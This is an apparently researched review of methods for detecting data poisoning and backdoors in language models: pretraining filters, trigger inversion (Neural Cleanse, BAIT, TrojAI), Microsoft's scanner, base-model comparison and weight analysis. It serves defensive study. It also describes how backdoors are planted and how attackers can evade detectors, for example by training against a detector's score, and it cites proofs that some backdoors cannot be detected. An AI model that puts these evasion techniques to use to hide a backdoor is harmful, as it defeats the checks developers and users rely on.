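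A defender can save money by running a cheap filter on every document and a better one only on the documents the first flags. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used this arrangement to remove unwanted knowledge, including material about biological hazards, from pretraining data. A list of blocked terms picked out documents for a neural classifier to check. Filtering in stages did less damage to the models' general knowledge than a single stage, but was slightly worse at removing the unwanted knowledge. The researchers could write the list because they knew which subject they were looking for. Someone screening for an unknown backdoor has no such list, and any poison that the cheap filter misses never reaches the better one.

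### What happened when researchers tried filtering

Neither Souly and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a filter. In their 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues predict that filters for unpredictable text might catch the gibberish poison and that toxicity filters might catch some of the harmful answers. They expect the other two kinds of poison to pass most filters because both are written in normal English.

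The best filtering result comes from *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which used harmless poison to let dataset owners check whether somebody had trained a model on their data. The models learned a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training data, so a defender who searched the corpus for that response would find nothing. But the poison looked like nonsense, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it as low quality, so the researchers conclude that it is easy to filter out. They don't report how much clean text the classifier also rated as low quality, although many developers would discard such text anyway.

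Graf and colleagues tested poison that read more naturally. They inserted it into saved copies of web pages, without touching any live site, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, the public pretraining data behind Olmo 3. Of the pages whose poison survived text extraction, 5.5% passed every filter, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original text. As a detector of poison, the pipeline therefore had a true positive rate of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 92.8%, barely better than discarding pages at random. The filtering would still force an attacker to poison about 18 times as many pages as without the filters. Repeatedly revising the poison to suit the filters did not significantly improve its chances of passing.

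Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting, which some developers use to improve the quality of web text. They had a language model paraphrase poisoned documents that had passed the filters, one paragraph at a time. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents and repeated prompts in 1.0%, so rewriting removed nearly all of a kind of poison that Zhang and colleagues expected filters to miss. Harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but their trigger survived in only 6.7%, which should break most of the link between trigger and answer that a backdoor needs. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten documents to see what effect the remaining poison had.

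Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. A developer who keeps the corpus can screen it again whenever a better filter appears, although removing newly found poison from a finished model may mean repeating the training. Godey and colleagues put three kinds of harmless poison into the pretraining data of all their models and released the data, the models and hundreds of intermediate versions. Other researchers can therefore test filters on a corpus of realistic size that is known to contain poison.

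## The TrojAI programme: reconstructing triggers from a model

A defender who has a finished model but not its training data can try trigger inversion, which means reconstructing the trigger from the model itself. TrojAI, a US government research programme, tested this approach on thousands of models and found that it worked well on most image and text classifiers. There is much less evidence that it works on large language models.

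### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced trigger inversion for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They reasoned that it normally takes large changes to make a classifier label every picture "bird", because each picture has to gain the features of a bird. But if a backdoor makes the classifier label any picture with a small coloured mark "bird", changing a few pixels is enough. The defender can therefore measure, for each label, the smallest change that makes the classifier give every picture that label, then check whether one label needs an unusually small change.

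A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for each pixel, and the mask $m$ gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1. Where the mask is 0, the picture $x$ stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

For each label $y_t$, the defender takes a set of clean pictures and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

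The first term is small when the network $f$ labels the altered pictures $y_t$. The second sums the mask values, so it is small when the trigger covers few pixels. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it so that the trigger worked on more than 99% of the pictures. Pixel colours and mask values vary continuously, so an optimiser can follow the gradient to improve the trigger step by step.

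The search returns a trigger for every label, even in a clean model, so the defender has to compare their sizes. Suppose a classifier has seven labels, and the values in each trigger's mask sum to 12, 52, 58, 64, 70, 74 and 80 respectively. The median is 64. The distances from it are 52, 12, 6, 0, 6, 10 and 16, and their median is 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 14.8. The smallest trigger is 52/14.8 = 3.5 of these units below the median, and the next smallest is 0.8 below. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 2, so the defender flags the first label.

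The tests covered six backdoored models that recognised digits, road signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. The method identified the attacker's target label each time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 of 1,283 labels in one face recogniser and one label in another.

The reconstructed trigger sometimes differed from the planted one. In the digit model, the attacker's trigger covered 16 pixels, and the search found a 12-pixel version in the same corner. In one face recogniser, the planted square covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a pattern equivalent to 311 pixels in a different part of the picture. These reconstructions are good enough for detection, but the mismatch may hinder removal. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that a defender who wants to remove the backdoor by retraining needs a trigger close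 to the original. The review also notes that the method works less well on large triggers.

Neural Cleanse needs some clean, labelled pictures, but they don't have to come from the training set. Wang and colleagues mostly used training pictures and found that test pictures worked about as well. The 2020 review also describes DeepInspect, which starts with no pictures and reconstructs substitutes from the model. DeepInspect seems to detect backdoors less well than Neural Cleanse, so even a small trusted dataset may be worth having.

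The search takes longer for models with more labels. It took 5.2 hours for the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, but only 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unpromising labels early. For larger models with 2,622 labels, a full search could take up to 17 days.

### Why the search is harder for language models

Text, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't change by tiny amounts. There is no word halfway between "copper" and "kettle", so an optimiser can't simply follow the gradient from one to the other.

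The output is a bigger problem because a language model can write anything, so the defender can't try every possible target in turn, as they could with a classifier's labels. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 2, whose 32,000-token vocabulary allows $32{,}000^7$ (about $3 \times 10^{31}$) possible targets only seven tokens long. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the target in the right order.

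Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the target together. They planted a known backdoor in Llama 2 7B and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target gave 0.1.

Ordinary words can also look like triggers. For example, "magnificent" naturally makes a model more likely to call a film review positive. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore excludes words already strongly associated with the suspected target. This requires clean examples for each possible target, which is practical for a classifier with two labels but not for a model that writes free text.

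### BAIT: searching for the target

Shen and colleagues' solution, BAIT, searches for the target instead of the trigger. It works because, during training, the model learns to predict each token of the target from everything before it, including both the trigger and the target's earlier tokens. If the target sentence appears nowhere else in the data, its opening becomes a strong cue for the rest, even without the trigger.

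Suppose the cooking assistant answers every triggered question with "Turnips are the best vegetable". BAIT takes 20 clean prompts, such as a question about boiling an egg, and starts each answer with "Turnips". The model then tends to continue with "are the best vegetable", whatever the question was. If those four words have average probabilities of 0.90, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98 across the prompts, the sequence's score is their mean, 0.96. Starting the answers with "Boil" would produce a different continuation for each question and a much lower score. The defender doesn't know the first word, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the sequence with the highest score. Shen and colleagues classify a model as backdoored if that score is above 0.9.

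They also derived an approximate lower bound on $Q(t)$, the average probability of the target's $t$-th token once the earlier ones are in place:

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, $m$ is the number of tokens in the target, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. $\alpha$ is the average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ is the average probability of the correct answer on clean examples. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, a poison rate of 1% and a ten-token target, every token after the first should have a probability of at least 0.78.

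A poison rate of 1% is enough because the vocabulary is so large that the second term in the denominator almost vanishes. The strength of the backdoor matters much more. If $\alpha$ is only 0.1, the bound for the tenth token falls to 0.08. The real probability may be higher, but the theory no longer guarantees a clear signal.

A small set of prompts can also mislead the search. One test model's target began "We have kidnapped you". Over 20 prompts, the average probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for "are". A simple version of BAIT therefore chose "are", produced a sentence about hiring a web developer, and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. To cope with small samples, the full version considers several likely tokens when the choice is unclear and checks which one leads to a confident next token.

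Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six kinds of attack and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. BAIT's average was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for triggers. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, not its weights, and the tests included three closed models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues have built another detector on the same signal, which they call "sequence lock".

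BAIT's main weakness is that it searches for one particular sequence of words. Shen and colleagues concentrated on backdoors with a fixed target, although they also tested some with paraphrased targets. If the cooking assistant praised turnips in new words each time, there might be no single sentence to find. A preference, such as the love of Catholicism in Phantom Transfer, would be even harder to find.

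Trying every token is also slow. A thorough search of a model with a 256,000-token vocabulary took more than an hour, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), from Microsoft, calls searching the whole vocabulary infeasible for many modern models. An hour seems acceptable for one small model, but searching a very large model or a whole library of models would take much longer.

### TrojAI's hidden models

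IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2020. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often can't see the training data for the models they use. TrojAI did little work on finding poison in datasets, so its results don't show how much access to the training data would have helped.

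The programme ran as a series of rounds, each with a new collection of models, about half of them backdoored. Research teams wrote detectors that examined a model and returned the probability that it contained a backdoor. NIST released some labelled models for development and kept the test models hidden on its computers, where it ran the teams' detectors without network access. Teams could submit about twice a day, which let them tune their detectors to the hidden test set. Most rounds therefore had a third set of models to check for such tuning, but the rounds on large language models did not.

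In total, the evaluators built 19,264 models. They classified images, detected objects, analysed text, played simple games or spotted malicious software. Only 194 of them, or 1%, were large language models.

Two families of detector did best.

**Weight analysis** looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights. The defender summarises the weights of many models with statistics such as averages and extremes, then trains a classifier to tell known clean models from backdoored ones. This is fast and needs no inputs, but the labelled models must resemble the suspect one. One such detector reached an AUC of at least 0.96 in four of six rounds. In an object detection round that mixed several datasets and network designs, it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

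**Trigger inversion** scored 0.93 in the same round, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach overall. The teams had to extend Neural Cleanse considerably. Some TrojAI triggers affected only one class of image, so a detector might have to search every pair of classes, which for ten classes means 90 searches instead of ten. Other triggers tinted the whole picture, which broke the assumption that a trigger is small. One response was to search for unusual patterns in the network's activations as well as in the image's pixels. In one object detection round, older methods would have needed about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes. A new method, ODSCAN, finished in a few minutes by concentrating on the most promising classes and parts of the picture.

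PICCOLO searches for triggers in text classifiers, where an optimiser can't move gradually from one word to another. It represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which the optimiser can adjust smoothly. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most probable words, so it doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. Across 3,839 text classifiers, its AUC was about 0.9.

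The table shows the best trigger inversion result in a selection of rounds.

| Round | Labelled models released | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
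| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

Every round had different models and triggers, so the scores don't measure progress over time. They show that trigger inversion carried over well from images to text classifiers, even when NIST released far fewer labelled models. But the method needed a lot of adaptation for each new kind of model, and the network traffic result shows that the adaptation didn't always succeed.

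BAIT and detectors from three other teams achieved perfect scores in the language model round. The round had only 12 test models, so these scores are weak evidence of near-perfect detection. A detector that judged each model correctly 95% of the time would get all 12 right in about 54% of such tests.

The round also suited BAIT because the evaluators had used fixed phrases for both triggers and responses, which Reese and colleagues acknowledge made the backdoors easy to detect. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had learned this trigger would complete it after seeing only "mercury". The evaluators later planted subtler behaviour, in which a model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product, often in new words. This behaviour is much closer to the cooking assistant's praise of turnips. A round in October 2024 had 136 hidden language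 models, but the final report's table of trigger inversion results stops at April 2024.

Clean models caused many false alarms throughout the programme because some had natural weaknesses that worked like planted triggers, as with the tennis ball in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiment. A method called Ex-Ray reduced these false alarms. When a search finds a pattern that turns one class into another, Ex-Ray compares the pattern's effect on the network's activations with the ordinary differences between the two classes. If they largely match, it treats the pattern as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

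Researchers also ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors would have missed backdoors unlike the ones they were built to find.

### How intensely the backdoor was trained

Whoever builds a benchmark decides how to train the backdoored models in it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice affects detection. They varied the training intensity, which depends mainly on the poison rate, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes through the data. They report that standard benchmarks, including TrojAI's, use moderate settings.

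Both trigger inversion and classifiers trained on example models did well at those settings, but significantly worse when the backdoor training was either gentler or more aggressive. It makes sense that gentler training leaves fainter traces, but the drop under aggressive training is more surprising, because it means a stronger backdoor isn't necessarily easier to find. A high benchmark score therefore applies to a fairly narrow range of backdoors.

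TrojAI's follow-up tests partly support this. The April 2024 round included a backdoored language model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models that had failed this requirement. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. In a question-answering round, however, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05 on models with much weaker backdoors. Weak backdoors are therefore not always hard to detect, and the language model result is again based on very few models.

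Another TrojAI analysis found that many detectors worked well on unfamiliar network designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.

This matters most when the attacker trains the model, because they can choose all the settings and test the result against public detectors. Someone who poisons a shared dataset controls the number of poisoned examples but not the learning rate or the number of passes over the data. The developer chooses those without knowing about the backdoor, but the settings may still fall outside the range that benchmarks cover. For instance, a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus are a far smaller share of the data than the 10% to 20% that Wang and colleagues used. Developers could check a detector by using their normal training settings to plant a harmless backdoor in a test model and seeing whether the detector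 finds it.

### Backdoors that no detector can find

Better detectors can't catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no practical test can detect.

Their first result covers a defender who can only query the model. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but other people can verify. The trainer can take any classifier and add a backdoor that responds only to inputs with a valid signature. A defender without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. The proof assumes that this is infeasible, so running more queries or choosing them better would not help.

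The second result covers a defender who can see everything about the model, including its weights and training data. It applies only to certain algorithms that learn from random features, where part of the model consists of random numbers that training doesn't adjust. The attacker uses the agreed data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no feasible test can distinguish the altered numbers from properly generated ones. Publishing the training data would not expose this backdoor, because the data is clean. But a defender who had the data and the algorithm could avoid the backdoor by training a new model with their own random numbers.

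Reese and colleagues cite this work as support for a different approach, weakening possible backdoors without first detecting them. TrojAI added rounds for this approach in its final year. Each entry's score was the proportional fall in attack success multiplied by the share of general ability that the model kept, so complete removal with no loss of ability would score 1. The best entry on a leaderboard for language models scored 0.52.

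Goldwasser and colleagues' second result is a proof of concept for a simple kind of model, and nobody has shown that it extends to large language models trained in the usual way. Both results also require an attacker who controls the training process. Someone who only adds examples to a public dataset can't build a signature check into the model or choose its random numbers, so the theorems don't rule out a reliable way to detect such an attack.

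## Microsoft's scanner and comparisons with the base model

BAIT searches for a backdoor's target because there are far too many possible triggers to try. A scanner from Microsoft narrows down the possible triggers instead. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a poisoned model tends to memorise the poisoned examples in its training data, so the scanner gets the model to write out pieces of that data and looks for the trigger there. The scanner needs the model's files, but not the training data, the base model or an example of the bad behaviour.

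### How the scanner works

1. **Extract training text.** A chat model's training data has a marker that opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including that marker and lets it continue. The model then writes a user's prompt itself, often one close to a training example. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings, such as how much randomness to allow in choosing each token.
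2. **Collect recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's responses with and without each of the ten best candidates.

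The score in step 3 is a loss, so lower values are more suspicious. For a candidate $x$ and a set $P$ of ordinary prompts, it is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the balance between three signs of a trigger:

- **Attention** is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the processing of a later one. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. It tends to be low for a trigger, which a backdoored model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
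- **Entropy** measures how unpredictable the response is. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model produce nearly the same words every time. It includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since those responses are predictable too.
- **Divergence** measures how unlikely the model's normal response becomes once the candidate is present.

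If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens the model writes for the prompt alone, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability it gives each of them after the candidate, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, then

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the natural logarithm of which is about 11.8. For the true trigger, the attention is 0.01, the entropy is 0.1, and the normal tokens have an average log-probability of −12. Dividing −12 by 11.8 gives a divergence term of −1.02. For a harmless phrase, the attention is 0.05, the entropy is 2, and the average log-probability is −1.5, so the divergence term is −0.13. With weights of 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence, the trigger scores −0.14 and the harmless phrase scores 1.18.

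Entropy accounts for most of that gap, so the search relies heavily on the trigger producing a fixed response. The cooking assistant would be a difficult case because, when a question mentions a copper kettle, it still gives advice that depends on the question before it praises turnips. For fixed responses, the scanner calculates the loss over only the first ten tokens, and the turnips would probably appear after that.

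### What it found

The researchers tested two kinds of backdoor. In the first, a special word in the prompt made the model repeat a hostile sentence. They trained 39 such models and downloaded two more, and the models ranged in size from 270 million to 14 billion weights. To test a candidate trigger, the scanner put it in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It flagged the model if the similarity of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by more than 0.5.

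The scanner detected 36 of the 41 poisoned models (88%) and often recovered the exact trigger. Part of the trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, just one of the trigger's five tokens did so about half the time.

Two of the five misses occurred because step 2 dropped the trigger. In the other three, the search ranked fragments of the hostile sentence above the trigger. Two of those fragments were long enough that a person reading the candidate list would probably have become suspicious.

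The second kind of backdoor made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of insecure code, and it detected five of the six models. The defender has to know to check for insecure code, which makes this test less general. For this task, the researchers also changed the loss weights to 0.6 for attention and 0.2 for entropy.

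One of the five successful candidates was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger, and it might also lead a clean model to write insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the similarity test, but the researchers give no false positive rate for the insecure-code test.

They also reran BAIT on their fixed-response models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models (compared with 100% for the new scanner), 77% of the Llama 3.1 8B models (compared with 83%) and 43% of a group of small Qwen models (compared with 67%). BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, which were from Google's Gemma family. BAIT often selected a harmless sequence that scored higher than the true target, and it then needed another language model to judge which sequences looked suspicious.

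BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed. They match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, so the rerun may have included an extra model in each of those groups. The differences between BAIT and the new scanner are therefore only approximate. A third method, ICLScan, did worse than the new scanner in all four groups, even when the researchers gave it the exact target.

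According to Microsoft's announcement, the scanner can't examine a model that is available only through queries, works best on fixed responses, and may miss triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. The researchers have tested it only on language models, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### When a model does not reveal its poison

The scanner can find a trigger only if it appears often in the extracted text. This was likely in the test models because half of their training examples were poisoned. For the fixed-response backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the extracted outputs, depending on the model family. A model that reproduced its training data evenly would have reached about 50%. The outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, which is some evidence that the models memorised the poisoned examples more strongly,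 but much of the scanner's success may reflect the amount of poisoned data.

Only 0.5% of the examples in the cooking assistant's data are poisoned. If the model reproduced its data evenly, copper kettles would appear in two or three of the 510 outputs. Step 2 follows only the largest group of similar outputs, so it would probably discard those two or three.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's released scanner without changes on four models with explicit triggers. The scanner flagged two of them, whose triggers appeared in 288 and 316 of the 510 outputs, but missed the other two.

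Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked for memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. The model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and about 5% of its training examples contained this trigger. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the full scanner, but it would probably have failed, since an obsessive tone has no fixed wording that could recur across outputs.

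*TARE* (2026) reports a much larger search that also found nothing. The backdoor worked every time, but none of the 300,000 samples from the model contained any of the planted text. This is weaker evidence against the scanner, because the samples began with short random prefixes rather than a chat marker, and the search was for the target text rather than the trigger. The planted text was also made up of random tokens, which may be harder to memorise than ordinary language.

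Memorisation therefore helps most when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the poison makes up much of the fine-tuning data. A defender with access to such a model's training data would hardly need a scanner, because counting unusual strings would reveal a phrase that appears in half the examples.

### False alarms in a large repository

Microsoft designed the scanner for checking many models at once, so its false positive rate matters a great deal. Thirteen clean models are too few to measure it. If a scanner wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, and its errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms in 13 is $(1-f)^{13}$. The highest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is

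$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.206$$

The false positive rate could therefore still be about 20%. One of the 13 models also came close to the threshold. When the researchers put a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology before the test questions, that model's answers became unusually similar.

Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models, one in 1,000 is poisoned, and the scanner's actual false positive rate is only 1%. If the scanner detects 88% of poisoned models, as it did in the test, it flags 88 of the 100 poisoned models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. With a false positive rate of 20.6%, about one in 235 would be real.

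The false positive rate would have to fall below 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. The researchers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with similar confidence that the rate is below even 0.1%. Larger benchmarks such as *ToxScreen* (2026) can at least narrow the range of possible rates.

False alarms are less of a problem if they are quick to check. Each one comes with a candidate trigger, which a person can try on a few prompts. At ten minutes each, the 1,087 alarms in the 1% example would take one person between four and five working weeks. The owner of a large repository could spare that time, but a company choosing between two models may reject the flagged one without checking.

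### Comparing responses with the base model

The scanner looks for a trigger, so it can't detect poison that works without one. Sun and colleagues ran it on 18 models that added a planted name, or a sentence containing one, whenever they performed a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The scanner flagged none of them, although fragments of the planted content appeared in the text it extracted from all 18.

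Their own method, Localize-and-Detect, compares the suspect model with its base model using only queries. The auditor needs the probabilities of each model's five most likely next tokens and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one.

The method first looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The base model writes the start of a response to each prompt, and both models then predict every token of that text. The auditor measures how much their predictions differ and picks the three tasks with the largest average difference. On each of these tasks, the auditor samples 90 responses from both models and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's responses and in none of the base model's.

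Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the poisoned task in 56 models and flagged one clean model in a separate set of 30. It did better when the attack had worked, identifying the task in 45 of the 53 poisoned models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses to the poisoned task.

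The search for repeated phrases needed the base model to avoid false alarms. Without it, the search flagged 28 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning also teaches a model to repeat certain phrases. For example, one clean model used the word "record" in almost every response to the task it had learned.

The method's main limitation is that it relies on the auditor's list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It would be just as likely to miss the turnips unless one of the auditor's tasks involved copper kettles.

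### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues use a comparison that can sometimes point towards an unknown trigger. They fine-tune a clean public model, called the anchor, until its activations on several thousand ordinary prompts closely match the suspect model's. The anchor then reproduces the suspect's normal behaviour.

If none of the prompts for the cooking assistant mention copper kettles, the copy cannot learn the backdoor. When the defender later asks both models about a copper kettle, their activations should differ more than usual. Questions about brass kettles or copper pans may also produce a difference, because they resemble the trigger enough to partly activate whatever detects it.

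For a prompt $x$, the score adds up the differences in direction between the two models' activations at every layer $l$:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)\cdot h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)}{\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\|}\right)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. A layer adds 0 to the score if the activations point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The defender sorts test prompts by score and reads the highest-scoring ones. The suspect model doesn't have to generate any text, so the method can detect a backdoor even when none of the prompts trigger it.

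The researchers tested the method on eight backdoored models, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, even though they did not make the model quote Voldemort. Across the eight models, the method's rankings scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups fill the top ten places in the right order. A random order would score about 0.02.

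Most of the 518 groups covered everyday subjects, but the researchers deliberately included a few that were close to the triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to cover enough subjects to come close to it by chance. This would be very difficult if the trigger were an arbitrary string with no related subject. Two of the test models had such triggers, and their top groups were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and similar crimes. From the ranking, a defender could suspect that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but couldn't work out the trigger.

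The anchor can be the suspect's own base model or a relative that shares that base, and for those two models it was a relative. An anchor from a different family also worked, but much less well. When a Llama anchor replaced a Qwen one on two backdoored Qwen models, the top-ten score fell from 0.54 to 0.10 on one and from 0.62 to zero on the other.

Each suspect model requires its own fine-tuning run, and all the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion weights. The method produces a ranking even for a clean model, and Haselhorst and colleagues set no threshold for calling a model poisoned, so they have no false positive rate to compare with the scanner's. They did test an attacker who trains the suspect model to evade the method. The backdoor then worked less than half the time in all six versions of the test, but they ran it only on the Harry Potter model.

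### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a particular token, the changes to its early layers should affect that token unusually strongly.

The defender needs the weights of the suspect and its base model, along with those of about six clean models that other people have fine-tuned from the same base. One of the clean models serves as a reference. The defender subtracts its weights from the suspect's to get the difference $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix, then runs the base model to find $x_l[k]$, the typical input that token $k$ produces at layer $l$. The token's raw score is

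$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average of } \|\Delta W\, x_l[k]\| \text{ over the matrices that read the input at layer } l$$

This measures how much the change in weights affects the layer's response to the token. The raw score is almost useless by itself, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models gave raw scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ of its scores in comparisons between clean models:

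$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Suppose the word "the" has a raw score of 8 and "kettle" has a raw score of 3. In the clean comparisons, "the" averages 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its $z$ is 0.5. "Kettle" averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its $z$ is 10. Standardising the scores therefore moves "kettle" ahead of "the". The method takes the highest score for each token (a word or word fragment) across the early layers and returns the top-scoring token.

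Khilar tested this method on backdoors that made a model agree with a user's wrong answer. For all 14 ordinary backdoored models, drawn from two small model families, the method picked out part of the true trigger from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before inventing most of these triggers. In a separate test on six other backdoors, deleting the recovered token from prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, so knowing part of a trigger can be enough to block a backdoor.

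The same scores can also flag whole models. At first, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their training had used a different learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still flagged every backdoored model in the test. By the same calculation as for Microsoft's scanner, no false alarms in six models is compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 40%.

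Khilar also tested the method against attacks designed to evade it. The method still found the trigger in most models when the attack only restricted which layers could learn the backdoor, but two other attacks defeated it. One kept the evidence outside the layers the method examines. The other used the method's score during training to keep the trigger from ranking first, with no loss of attack success or normal accuracy. Both require control of the training process, so someone who can only add examples to a shared dataset could not use either.

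Khilar's main tests all used models with at most 0.5 billion weights and the same artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training prompts. The weights that reveal the trigger don't seem to make the backdoor work, because restoring all of them to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%.

### What each method needs

None of the four methods needs the training data, but they differ in the other models they require.

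| Method | Access to the suspect | Base model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | Model files | Not needed | A test for the target behaviour |
| Sun and colleagues | Queries that return token probabilities | Needed, through queries | A list of tasks that includes the poisoned one |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, to read activations | Not needed, but a related clean model works best | Ordinary prompts, test prompts close to the trigger and a fine-tuning run |
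| Khilar | Weights, without running the model | Needed, with its weights | About six clean models fine-tuned from the same base |

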